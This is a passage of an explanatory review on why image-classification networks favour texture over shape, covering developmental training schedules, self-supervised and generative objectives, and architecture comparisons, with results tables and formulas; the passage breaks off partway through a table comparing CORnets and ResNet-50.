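- Weak blur imitated how far out of focus an object typically is just before a person looks at it. They based this on eye-tracking measurements from everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. About 69% of the images were clear, and most of the rest had a blur of one pixel.
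- Strong blur used $\sigma$ values of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often, to imitate the drop in resolution away from the center of gaze.

Weak blur raised shape bias slightly in all 16 classes. With strong blur, the networks chose the shape over the texture more than 60% of the time. All the networks trained on gray images without random crops, so color and cropping cannot explain the differences between the three conditions. But they could help explain why the effect was larger than in the study by Yoshihara and colleagues, who used random crops.

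For objects, blurring images only early in training seemed to have little effect. Networks became more shape-biased when training continued to include blurred images, and this did not require a training schedule.

### From measurements of people to a training schedule

In *Getting into Shape*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated human development more closely by simulating how acuity, color vision and contrast sensitivity change over the first 25 years of life. They called this a developmental visual diet. The same team describes the method in full, with many more experiments, in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*.

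The researchers collected published measurements of each ability from birth to 25 years and fitted a smooth curve to each set. The curves convert a simulated age in months into settings for three changes to a training image.

The first is Gaussian blur. Its width depends on the image width $w$ in pixels and on visual acuity $x$, written as the fraction that opticians use:

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \times (20/600) \times w}{100\,x}$$

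A person with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal vision can make out from 600 feet. For an image 224 pixels wide, this acuity corresponds to a blur of about 9 pixels, and normal 20/20 vision to about 0.3. By the formula in the previous section, stripes 40 pixels apart keep only 37% of their contrast under the 9-pixel blur, while even stripes 4 pixels apart keep about 90% under the 0.3-pixel blur.

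The second change reduces color by mixing the photograph with a gray copy of itself. If $S_t$ is color sensitivity at age $t$, from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult, the mixture is

$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}} + S_t\,I_{\text{color}}$$

The third change imitates contrast sensitivity. A Fourier transform splits the image into wave patterns of different widths and directions, each with a certain power. The program deletes every pattern that is weaker than a threshold and reassembles the image from the rest. The threshold is

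$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how severe the limit is at birth, and $\lambda$ sets the age in months after which the threshold falls faster. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and a sensitivity of zero, the program deletes every pattern with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power.

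Unlike blur, this limit removes patterns that are weak, even if they are broad, and keeps fine patterns that are strong enough. The two still remove many of the same patterns, because fine patterns in photographs are usually weak. If power falls with fineness as steeply as Kihara and colleagues measured, an average pattern drops below the ten-thousandth threshold once it is about 40 times finer than the strongest one.

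Another setting controls how many months the simulated age advances with each training pass. The 25 years take 300 passes at one month per pass, 150 at two months and 75 at four. The networks in the full paper trained for 300 passes, so this setting determines how much of training uses immature vision. The researchers treat it as adjustable and do not claim that one pass corresponds to any particular amount of an infant's experience.

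The researchers tried different values of the three settings on mini-ecoset, which has 280,000 photographs in 112 classes, to see how shape bias traded off against accuracy. They chose three versions, one favoring shape bias, one favoring accuracy and one in between. They then applied the same settings without further tuning to ImageNet and to ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 broad classes. They mainly used ResNet-50 but also tested eight other architectures.

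### Shape bias compared with the baseline and with people

Lu and colleagues report these results for ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, along with human scores from earlier studies:

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Baseline without the developmental schedule | 45% |
| Schedule favoring accuracy | 71% |
| Balanced schedule | 81% |
| Schedule favoring shape | 87–91% |
| Four-year-old children | 88% |
| Adults | 96% |

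The test used unaltered cue-conflict images. The balanced schedule lowered accuracy on ecoset by 4.3 points. The schedule favoring accuracy raised it from 63% to 65% and also made the network strongly shape-biased. None of the ImageNet networks in the previous section became both strongly shape-biased and more accurate. Ecoset's broader classes may explain the difference, since a network may lose less accuracy on them by ignoring fine texture.

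The baseline of 45% is about twice the usual figure for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The full paper uses different photographs and labels, and its training recipe avoids very small crops, which the researchers expected to hinder shape learning. The recipe also includes rotation, brightness changes and some blur for all networks. The gain from 45% to 81% therefore comes on top of several measures that may already reduce texture bias. When the researchers removed the ordinary blur, the developmental schedule gave a similar result.

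The full paper usually scores each of the 16 classes separately and reports the median, whereas the original experiment pooled all the images. A few classes with very low shape bias would hardly change a median, so small differences from scores in other studies mean little. Differences of 26 to 46 points from a baseline are too large to dismiss in this way.

A network could also score high on cue-conflict images by learning to ignore a mismatched texture, without becoming much better at recognizing shapes. The researchers checked this with IllusionBench, a set of pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a market, whose parts together form the outline of an object. The networks trained on the developmental schedule recognized the hidden objects better than the other models tested, which included several large vision-language models. Networks trained on style-transfer images did poorly, despite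 their high shape bias. The developmental schedule apparently improved shape recognition, at least for these two kinds of images.

### When the preference appears

The researchers saved the network every five passes and tested each version. With the balanced schedule, strong shape bias appeared by a simulated age of 20 months, only ten passes into training, and mostly persisted to the end. They note that children also show a shape bias by about age two.

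The match in age is weak evidence, because it depends on the choice to count each pass as two months and because the word-learning tests for children are a different task. The persistence of the shape preference is more informative. It lasted for hundreds of passes after the poorest images, whereas networks in the earlier experiments lost most of what they had learned from blurred objects once the images became sharp.

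### Leaving out one aspect at a time

To find out which aspect of immature vision was responsible, the researchers trained seven networks on ecoset with the balanced schedule, one for each combination of the three changes. Limiting contrast sensitivity alone raised shape bias as much as the full schedule did, while acuity and color contributed much less. Contrast sensitivity also had the largest effect on accuracy with noisy and otherwise damaged images, although combining all three changes worked best there.

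The researchers suggest that broad, high-contrast patterns show an object's structure, while low-contrast patterns look like little more than uniform texture, even when they are broad. Blur removes only fine patterns, so it keeps broad ones whatever their contrast. A contrast limit keeps only the high-contrast ones. If this is right, earlier studies concentrated on the wrong aspect of infant vision.

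Some caution is warranted because the researchers trained each of the seven networks only once. The spread they report is across the 16 classes, so it does not show how much the result would vary between training runs with different random starting values. An effect that accounts for the whole gain is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but smaller differences between the combinations could be.

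The comparison also doesn't hold constant how long each change lasts. Acuity is close to the adult level within the first few years of life, and each pass represents two months, so the first three years take only 18 of the 300 passes. Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly, so its limit affects many more training images. Jang and Tong's results suggest that blur might have had a larger effect if it had lasted as long. The researchers mention the slower maturation of contrast sensitivity as a possible reason for its larger effect.

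The experiment also doesn't show that fine detail is unimportant, because the contrast limit removes much of it too. A fairer test would apply a blur and a contrast limit for the same number of passes, with both removing the same total power from each image. If the contrast limit still produced more shape bias, the difference would have to come from which patterns it removes.

The exact form of the limit matters less. The researchers replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual one, and in another test they let sensitivity vary with the fineness of the pattern, as it does in people. Shape bias rose about as much with each version, but they again trained most of these networks only once.

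### Whether the order matters

A developmental schedule changes both the mix of images and their order. The network trains on many degraded images as well as clear ones, and this mixture might produce the shape bias by itself. The results with strong blur show that a mixture in random order can make a network shape-biased.

The researchers tested this by shuffling the balanced schedule, putting the simulated ages in random order. They trained three networks in chronological order and three in random order. From a simulated age of about 20 months, the networks trained in chronological order had a higher shape bias. During the middle and later parts of training, the chronologically trained networks assigned more cue-conflict images to the shape class and fewer to the texture class.

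This is the best evidence that order matters, because it comes from repeated runs and the two groups differed only in the sequence. Features learned early, when little texture was available, probably continued to guide the chronological networks' later learning. These networks also finished on clear images, which resemble the test images more closely, but this is a less likely explanation. Greater familiarity with clear images should have helped them recognize textures as well, yet they chose textures less often.

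Cai and colleagues included a similar control in a study of self-supervised learning. They trained networks on about 35,000 frames from a camera worn on a young child's head. For the first 30% of training, the frames changed in stages from blurred and nearly gray to sharp and colorful. The rest of training used the ordinary augmentation of SimCLR or of DINO, a method that trains one network to match another's output for different views of an image. Training also encouraged similar features for neighboring frames. The schedule had no separate limit on contrast sensitivity.

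The researchers compared this training with a version that shuffled the early stages and with standard training on the same frames. They tested a ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The table gives their shape scores, averaged over three runs:

| | Staged | Shuffled | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet | 45.1% | 34.2% | 41.1% |
| SimCLR, ViT | 29.1% | 21.1% | 19.8% |
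| DINO, ResNet | 24.0% | 21.7% | 19.3% |
| DINO, ViT | 19.2% | 10.1% | 19.1% |

The staged order beat the shuffled order in all four cases, by 2 to 11 points. It also beat standard training by about 4 to 9 points in three cases, but the two were practically equal for DINO with the vision transformer. The standard errors are as large as 4.6 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Standard training also didn't encourage similar features for neighboring frames, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the degraded images.

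These scores are not comparable with the others in this section. Cai and colleagues used only three classes of cue-conflict images. They also divided each network's number of shape answers by the number of images that any of the three networks compared in the same row had classified by shape or texture. An image that a network assigned to neither class could therefore still lower its score, so a score below 50% does not necessarily mean the network is texture-biased in the usual sense.

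In the test with black silhouettes, staged training raised accuracy from 51.1% to 62.2% for DINO with the vision transformer but lowered it from 54.4% to 41.1% for SimCLR with the ResNet. SimCLR with the ResNet had the highest shape score in the table, so it is doubtful that the score reflects a general ability to recognize outlines.

Cai and colleagues also reversed the order, but they tested those networks on ordinary and damaged images, not for shape bias. In one experiment with color alone, they measured the networks' errors on damaged images as a percentage of AlexNet's. Training from gray to color gave the lowest error, 84.8%, compared with 87.3% when the stages were shuffled and 90.8% with full color throughout. Training from color to gray gave 94.1%, which was worse than never using gray images.

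Continuing exposure to degraded images can produce much of the change in shape bias, and presenting images in a developmental order seems to add to it. It is harder to tell how much an early period of degraded images contributes by itself, because the contrast limit in the most successful schedule fades slowly and may act partly as continuing exposure. Researchers could separate the two effects by lifting the limit after the first few simulated years in one network and keeping it throughout training in another.

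## The training objective

Hermann and colleagues tested their idea that ImageNet's class labels make networks depend on texture because texture helps to distinguish narrow classes such as dog breeds. They compared networks trained on the labels with networks trained on the same photographs by self-supervised learning, where the task comes from the images themselves. If the idea is right, the self-supervised networks should depend less on texture.

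A large drop in texture bias would suggest that the labels cause the bias, although the new task might itself favor shape. If the bias remained, the labels would not be necessary for it, and the photographs or the augmentation would become more likely causes.

### Four tasks that need no labels

The experimenters tested four self-supervised objectives on ResNet-50 and two of them, rotation prediction and exemplar training, on AlexNet as well.

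In rotation prediction, the network learns to predict whether a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A network that can locate a dog's head and legs can more easily recognize that the dog is upside down.

In exemplar training, each batch contains eight altered copies of each of 512 photographs. Each copy is a random crop, and about two thirds of the copies are gray. The network converts each copy into a list of features, and training makes these features more similar for copies of the same photograph than for copies of different photographs.

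BigBiGAN trains a generator to turn random codes into images and an encoder to turn real photographs into codes. A third network, the discriminator, receives pairs of an image and a code and learns to identify which of the other two networks produced each pair. The generator and encoder learn to make their pairs indistinguishable. The experimenters then used the encoder's features to classify images.

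SimCLR makes two views of each photograph with random crops, color distortion and blur. For two views $i$ and $j$ of one photograph, training minimizes

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z$ is the network's output for a view, $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two outputs are, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum covers all the other views in the batch. The loss is low when the outputs for two views of the same photograph are more similar to each other than to the outputs for any other view. With 4,096 photographs per batch and two views of each, the network has to pick each view's partner from 8,191 candidates.

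None of these tasks trains a network to produce class labels, which the cue-conflict test requires. The experimenters therefore froze the convolutional layers and trained a classifier on their output using ImageNet's labels.

### Texture bias without labels

| Training | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias, ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 29.8% |
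| Rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% | 44.4% | 47.0% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% | 41.8% | 29.9% |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% | 55.4% | – |
| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% | 69.2% | – |
| Class labels with SimCLR's augmentation | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% | 76.3% | – |

The shape match, texture match and accuracy columns are for ResNet-50. All the networks remained texture-biased even when the main part of training used no labels, although AlexNet came close to 50% with rotation prediction. Exemplar training made the bias stronger in ResNet-50.

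Rotation prediction raised shape bias in both networks, but for different reasons. ResNet-50 mainly became worse at recognizing textures. Its shape match rose by less than a point, and the drop in texture match alone would have raised its shape bias from 21.9% to 31.2%. In AlexNet, texture match fell from 41.2% to 24.3%, but the network also classified more images by shape, with shape match rising from 17.5% to 21.6%.

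Hermann and colleagues suggest that rotation prediction reduces texture bias because textures that look the same at every angle are useless for the task. Their augmentation experiments provide a rough control. When they added rotated images to training with class labels and random crops, ResNet-50's shape bias barely changed, so seeing rotated photographs was not enough to reduce texture bias. A network trained with class labels should learn to ignore the angle, since a rotated dog is still a dog, whereas rotation prediction requires the network to identify the angle. The control isn't exact, because the experiments used different versions of ResNet-50 and the augmentation experiment rotated only some of the images.

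Exemplar training may favor texture because two small crops of one photograph often show the same surface but different parts of an object's outline. SimCLR also matches crops, but its color distortion and blur make surfaces harder to match. This explanation is speculative because Hermann and colleagues did not vary the crops or distortions within either method.

### Separating SimCLR's objective from its augmentation

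SimCLR produced the highest shape bias of the self-supervised ResNet-50s, 15.1 points above the network trained on labels. But color distortion and blur also raise shape bias in networks trained on labels, so the objective might not have contributed to the difference. The ResNet-50 trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentation, described in the section on augmentation, had a shape bias of 40.4%, slightly higher than SimCLR's.

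Training with SimCLR's objective instead of labels lowered shape bias by 3.4 points when the augmentation, photographs and basic architecture were the same. Both networks also came from SimCLR's published code, so this comparison is better controlled than the one with the ordinary supervised network, which came from a different collection of models.

The network trained on labels classified about 70 more of the 1,200 cue-conflict images by shape than SimCLR did, and about 55 more by texture. It recognized both cues better, as one might expect from its higher ImageNet accuracy, so the small difference in shape bias is weak evidence about whether labels favor shape. More importantly, a network trained on ordinary labels can have all of SimCLR's advantage in shape bias.

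The control covers one objective and one pair of networks, so it does not show that objectives never matter. Nobody tested SimCLR's objective with the standard augmentation alone, and BigBiGAN and exemplar training have no matched control in this study.

### Labels in the readout

The self-supervised networks in the table did use ImageNet's labels, because their readouts were trained on them. Suppose a network's features describe shape and texture equally well. If texture predicts the labels better, the readout will give it more weight, and the network will appear texture-biased even though its self-supervised training favored neither cue.

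For AlexNet, Hermann and colleagues compared the three-layer readout used in the table above with a single-layer one. The single-layer readout gave a higher shape bias for all three objectives: 33.2% instead of 29.8% for class labels, 51.1% instead of 47.0% for rotation, and 31.7% instead of 29.9% for exemplar training. The larger readout raised texture match by 2 to 5 points but changed shape match by a point or less.

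These results are consistent with the concern that a readout trained on labels adds texture bias. The effect is small compared with the differences between objectives. However, the simpler readout was also trained on ImageNet's labels, so the comparison cannot show how much texture bias there would be without them.

Hermann and colleagues therefore ran another check without an ImageNet readout. For each cue-conflict image, they found the five other cue-conflict images with the most similar features, excluding any made from the same object photograph or the same texture photograph, since those could match for trivial reasons. They then used a vote among these five to decide whether the image belonged with images of the same shape, the same texture, both or neither. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

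| Training | Same shape | Same texture | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 4.3% | 60.5% | 2.2% | 33.0% |
| Rotation | 3.3% | 42.7% | 1.0% | 53.0% |
| Exemplar | 0.3% | 40.8% | 0.3% | 58.6% |
| BigBiGAN | 15.9% | 34.9% | 4.6% | 44.6% |

In all four networks, images with the same texture were much more likely to be neighbors than images with the same shape. The last three networks had not used class labels at any stage, so the readout cannot be the only source of their texture bias. For rotation prediction, shape received 7% of the votes that went to shape alone or texture alone, compared with the 32% shape bias measured with a readout. The readout therefore seems to have increased that network's use of shape rather than reduced it.

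The results for AlexNet were less consistent. Exemplar training again favored texture, by 30.6% to 3.6%, but rotation prediction favored shape, by 13.4% to 10.2%, and the supervised network was nearly balanced. Most of AlexNet's classifications matched neither cue, so these preferences are based on a minority of the images.

The check did not include SimCLR or the supervised network trained with SimCLR's augmentation, so the matched comparison between them still depends on readouts. Distances between features also mainly reflect the features that vary most. If a network encoded shape in a few weakly varying features, a readout could amplify them, but they would hardly affect the distances. The check is therefore good evidence that texture can dominate the features of a network trained without labels, but not that shape is missing from them.

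### Other contrastive networks

SimCLR was one of several contrastive methods that appeared around the same time. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight contrastive networks, all based on ResNet-50, with 24 supervised networks of many designs on the original cue-conflict images. Most of the contrastive networks had the same strong texture bias as ordinary supervised ones.

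The exceptions were three SimCLR networks of different widths, with shape biases of 39% to 42%. These scores are close to the 37.0% that Hermann and colleagues measured and to the 39% of Inception-V3, a supervised network.

The study also measured how often networks made mistakes on the same images, with a score, $\kappa$, that is zero when the overlap is no greater than chance. On cue-conflict images, edge drawings, and silhouettes, the mistakes of supervised and self-supervised networks overlapped as much as those of networks within either group. Both groups' mistakes overlapped much less with people's. This suggests that the two kinds of training led to similar ways of recognizing objects, at least after the readouts had learned the classes.

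Geirhos and colleagues trained the readouts for five of the eight networks on ImageNet's labels, so the concern about readouts applies here too. They did not match the augmentation, and left open whether that or the objective gave SimCLR its advantage. The matched control described above suggests that it was the augmentation. The section on test images covers a 2026 retest of contrastive models.

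### Reconstructing hidden patches

Many later self-supervised networks learn by masked image modeling. The training program hides some patches of a photograph, and the network must reconstruct them from the rest. This objective could plausibly favor texture, because reconstructing a hidden patch of a cat's side requires matching the surrounding fur.

In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared two vision transformers of the same size trained on ImageNet-1K, one with a masked method, SimMIM, and the other with a contrastive method, MoCo v3. On stylized images, the contrastive network relied more on shape than a supervised transformer did, while the masked network relied more on texture. The pattern was similar whether the researchers trained only a readout on class labels or continued training the whole network on them. The effect of the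 objective therefore seems to persist after later training with labels.

Two other measurements fit this result. A transformer updates its description of each patch with information from other patches. In the later layers of the contrastive network, this information came from more distant patches, which often traced the outline of the object. The masked network drew more on nearby patches. It also lost more accuracy on test images with added fine-grained noise, which suggests that it depended more on fine detail.

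*Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) also found a lower shape bias for a masked method, MAE, than for MoCo v3. The supervised network had the lowest shape bias of all, whereas Park and colleagues placed it between the other two. The studies used different masked methods, which may explain the disagreement. A variant of MAE, called C-MAE, had about the same shape bias as MoCo v3, so hiding patches does not necessarily lead to a strong preference for texture. With longer training, all the masked networks moved towards texture. The paper suggests that these networks quickly learn to complete an object's shape and then spend the rest of training on reproducing its texture.

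Park and colleagues kept data and network size the same in their main comparison, but not augmentation, because they mostly used official models, each with its own training recipe. Contrastive methods generally rely on strong augmentation such as color distortion and blur, while masked methods usually need little more than crops and flips. Given the SimCLR result, this is a serious gap in the comparison. Training a supervised or masked network with MoCo v3's augmentation might show that augmentation explains part of the contrastive network's advantage.

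Newer public models make it even harder to isolate the effect of the objective. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 vision transformers trained with labels, captions, masked images or self-distillation, in which a network learns to match another version of itself. The models also differed in training data and recipe. Many allowed accurate readouts on both natural and texturized images, so their features contained usable information about shape. This does not show that the networks would rely on shape when texture indicated another class.

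### Training with silhouettes

Another approach is to give a contrastive network a task it can solve only by using shape. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, did this with silhouettes, which have no surface texture. A separate program extracted the main object's silhouette from each photograph. The network converted the silhouettes into features, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar ones. The average of each group served as a "shape prototype", such as the typical outline of a long, low object.

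Training then made the features of each photograph similar to the prototype of its silhouette and different from the other prototypes:

$$\ell_{\text{shape}} = -\log \frac{\exp(v \cdot s_p/\phi_p)}{\sum_j \exp(v \cdot s_j/\phi_j)}$$

Here $v$ represents the photograph, $s_p$ its own prototype and $s_j$ each prototype in turn. The number $\phi_j$ adjusts for how tightly the members of a group cluster. The full objective added this loss to an ordinary contrastive loss.

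The researchers trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 and compared methods on the cue-conflict images. Only training with shape prototypes produced a shape bias above 50%. Another of their methods, which matched photographs to versions that kept the color of surfaces but removed shading, also raised shape bias, but the network remained texture-biased.

After 100 passes, the network with shape prototypes classified 70.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 62–66% for the existing self-supervised methods. After 400 passes, it reached only 71.8%, while the others reached 74–77%. The groups of similar silhouettes matched the object classes increasingly well at first, but the match later worsened. Shape alone was apparently not enough to separate the classes, much as Ge and colleagues found when they penalized local patterns too strongly.

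Switching to ordinary contrastive training after 100 passes raised the final accuracy to 78.0%. The paper's title recommends this sequence, but the network with a shape bias above 50% used shape prototypes throughout. It is therefore uncertain whether early shape training leaves a lasting preference for shape.

The main comparisons used the same photographs, network and length of training, and the photographs received standard contrastive augmentation. But the silhouettes were an additional source of data, designed to contain shape and no texture. The experiment therefore shows that an objective can produce a preference for shape when it comes with suitable images, but not that contrastive learning would do so by itself. Because the network and dataset were small, it is also unclear how well the method would work at a larger scale.

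### Adding language to class labels

An ordinary class label identifies a photograph as a tabby cat, but doesn't indicate that a tabby cat is more like a Siamese cat than like a truck. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding information about such similarities changes what a network learns. They kept the class labels and added a language model in two ways, without training it further.

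In explicit guidance, the language model converts a written description of each class into features. For a batch of $N$ images, the training program computes how similar every pair of images is according to the vision network, $S_v$, and how similar their class descriptions are according to the language model, $S_l$. It then adds a penalty for the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l \rVert^2$$

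In implicit guidance, the vision network's features pass through a block of the language model before reaching the classifier. The network learns from ordinary labels with no extra penalty.

Both methods shifted decisions towards shape on cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet. Explicit guidance also raised accuracy on TinyImageNet from 58.7% to 65.6%, and implicit guidance raised it to 60.0%. If these results hold up, a network can rely less on texture while still learning from class labels, provided that training also indicates how the classes are related.

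The training photographs were the same with and without guidance, but the language model added knowledge from its own training on text. The implicit method also used a different optimization procedure. The researchers checked that this procedure did not explain the method's gains in other tasks, and they found that assigning descriptions to the wrong classes lowered accuracy, but they did not test shape bias in either case. It is therefore unclear whether the meaning of the descriptions caused the shift towards shape or whether any similar constraint would have worked.

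### How texture bias changes while CLIP trains

CLIP learns from photographs with captions. One network processes the photograph and another the caption, and training makes their features similar when the caption belongs to the photograph. CLIP can classify an image without a readout trained on ImageNet by comparing the image with phrases such as "an image of a cat" and choosing the closest.

*Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) tracked the texture bias of an open version of CLIP over 65 training epochs. The researchers compared each cue-conflict image's similarity to a description of its shape class with its similarity to a description of its texture class. Texture bias was strong early in training and then gradually declined. The model also became less sensitive to noise during training.

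Masked networks showed the opposite trend, moving towards texture with longer training. The supervised Inception-ResNet v2 in the section on cropping behaved similarly to the caption-trained network. Its texture match peaked early and then fell, so an early reliance on texture is not specific to learning from captions.

The study followed a single training run and had no comparison network trained on the same photographs with class labels. Its data and scale also differed from those of the ImageNet experiments, so it cannot show that CLIP's objective caused the decline. Unlike the usual test, its test allowed only two answers. A model that recognized neither cue would have scored about 50%, whereas the usual test would have excluded most of its answers.

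CLIP's shape bias can also depend heavily on the final step from features to answers. Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 80% for a CLIP model when they described each class with a single phrase. When they combined 80 different phrases for each class, without changing the image network, the shape bias fell to 57%, while average accuracy on 17 sets of drawings and altered images rose from 55% to 71%. This 23-point difference in shape bias is larger than the gap between SimCLR and the ordinary supervised network in the study by Hermann and colleagues, so comparisons between objectives are unreliable unless the final step is the same.

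### Classifying with image generators

Models trained to generate pictures from text have the highest shape biases. Jaini and colleagues turned three of them into classifiers and found a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. Individual people scored between 92% and 99% on the same images.

Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. To classify an image, the researchers added noise to it and had the model remove the noise while following the prompt "A bad photo of a cat". They repeated this for every class and chose the class whose reconstruction was closest to the original:

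$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the test image, $x_t$ is the version with noise level $t$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction for class $y$. The factor $w_t$ weights each noise level, and the average is over many random samples of noise $\varepsilon$. If shape matters more than texture, the prompt for "dog" should give the closest reconstruction of an image with the shape of a dog and the texture of a clock.

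The procedure itself may favor shape. Noise hides fine texture in the test image, and the reconstructions usually contained little texture. Imagen also received the images at only 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking a 224-pixel image to that size removes any pattern that repeats more often than about every 7 pixels. However, low resolution cannot explain all the results, because Stable Diffusion worked with 512 by 512 pixel images.

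Jaini and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 57% by training it on class labels with diffusion-style noise, without a generative objective (see the section on augmentation). Noise could therefore explain much of the effect in diffusion models. Parti is evidence that noise is not the whole explanation, because it does not work by removing noise. It generates a picture piece by piece and classifies an image by calculating the image's probability under each prompt.

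Unlike the noise experiment, the comparison between generators and ordinary classifiers did not keep the network and dataset fixed. The generators were far larger than a ResNet-50 and learned from different images, with captions. Large models trained on labels can also have a high shape bias. For example, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained as a classifier on 4 billion images, had a shape bias of 87%.

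BigBiGAN comes closer to testing generative training on ImageNet itself, since it learned to produce ImageNet-like pictures without labels or captions. Its shape bias was 31.9%. The comparison is only partial, because BigBiGAN classified images with its encoder and a readout instead of by reconstructing them. Still, learning to generate ImageNet's photographs did not by itself give BigBiGAN features that favored shape.

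## Architecture

AlexNet had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 under every training objective that Hermann and colleagues tested on both. This suggests that a network's architecture affects its texture bias. It is less clear which parts of the architecture matter, and whether convolution makes texture bias inevitable or only more likely.

### How design could favor texture

Most filters in a modern convolutional network cover only 3 by 3 positions of the layer below. One filter can detect a few hairs or a short edge, but the network has to combine information over many layers to relate a cat's ear to its tail. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. With $L$ layers of filters $K$ positions wide, each moving one position at a time, the receptive field is $1 + L(K-1)$ positions wide. Fifteen layers of 3-wide filters therefore have the same receptive field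 width as one 31-wide filter.

Pixels near the edge of a feature's receptive field influence the feature much less than pixels near the center do, because fewer routes through the layers connect them to it. The effective receptive field is the area whose pixels have a substantial influence. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a theoretical result that the width of this area grows in proportion to $K\sqrt{L}$, where $K$ is the filter width and $L$ is the number of layers, so widening the filters enlarges it more than adding layers does.

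A simplified calculation shows why. If all the weights in a filter are equal, each layer shifts a route sideways by a random amount with a variance of $(K^2-1)/12$. The variances of the layers add up, so the typical spread is

$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{L(K^2-1)}{12}}$$

The spread is about 8.9 positions for a single 31-wide filter but only 3.2 for fifteen layers of 3-wide filters. It would take 120 such layers to reach 8.9. These figures are only illustrative, because real networks have unequal weights and also shrink the feature map between layers, which widens the spread in image pixels.

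Pooling is another possible cause. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer computes 2,048 features at each of 7 by 7 positions, and the network then averages each feature over all 49 positions:

$$\bar{x}_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} x_c(p)$$

Here $x_c(p)$ is the value of feature $c$ at position $p$. Rearranging the positions would not change the average, just as rearranging patches does not change a BagNet's answer. But ResNet-50's features can draw on much of the image, unlike a BagNet's, which depend on small patches, so the average would still reflect a feature that responds to a whole outline.

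The original cue-conflict scores from Geirhos and colleagues loosely fit the idea that small filters favor texture. AlexNet, which has 11×11 filters in its first layer, had a much higher shape bias than VGG-16, which uses only 3×3 filters. The two networks also differ in depth and accuracy, so this is only weak evidence.

### Sixteen networks trained alike

Hermann and Kornblith (2019) made a fairer comparison in *Exploring the Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the first version of the paper by Hermann and colleagues. They trained 16 high-performing architectures on ImageNet with the same batch size, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and augmentation. More accurate architectures tended to have a higher shape bias and a higher shape match, while texture match had no significant relationship with accuracy. Better architectures therefore seem to extract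 more information about shape without becoming worse at recognizing texture.

The trend among strong architectures does not extend to every convolutional network. AlexNet was much less accurate than ResNet-50 but had a higher shape bias.

*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) extended this analysis to many more architectures and again found that accuracy and shape bias rise together, although architecture families differed considerably. Networks with more units representing shape also tended to have fewer representing texture. This suggests that shape and texture features compete for space, which is harder to reconcile with the flat texture match among the 16 networks.

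Shape bias rose with accuracy across the 16 networks, whereas in the augmentation experiments it rose while accuracy fell. These results are compatible because the two comparisons change different things. The 16 networks were trained on the same images, and a better architecture could raise both shape bias and accuracy by using more of the information in them. The augmentation experiments kept the architecture fixed and altered the images, which made the network give up texture information that helps it classify ordinary photographs.

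Hermann and Kornblith also found the positive relationship puzzling because, if shape helps with ImageNet, networks should use it more than they do. The experiments on availability suggest that a network may keep relying on an easily extracted cue even when another cue would help more. The comparison of 16 architectures cannot test this explanation because the architectures differ in many ways at once.

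### Networks modeled on the brain, and attention instead of convolution

People have a strong tendency to classify images by shape rather than texture, so a network built like the human visual system might too. Hermann and Kornblith tested this with publicly available versions of three CORnets, networks whose layers correspond to areas of the primate visual cortex. CORnet-Z is the simplest. CORnet-R adds recurrent connections, which process an image in repeated steps instead of a single pass. CORnet-S had the highest Brain-Score, a measure of how well a network predicts brain activity and behavior.

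They also tested whether convolution itself causes texture bias, using a ResNet-50 with local self-attention in place of every convolutional layer. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image, whereas self-attention calculates the weight for each neighboring position from its content and relative location. They trained the self-attention network and an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same settings.

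| | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-Z | 14.9% | 9.2% | 52.2% |
| CORnet-R | 36.7% | 19.6% | 33.8% |
| CORnet-S | 20.3% | 13.3% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-50 with convolution | 23.2% | 14.4% | 47.7% |
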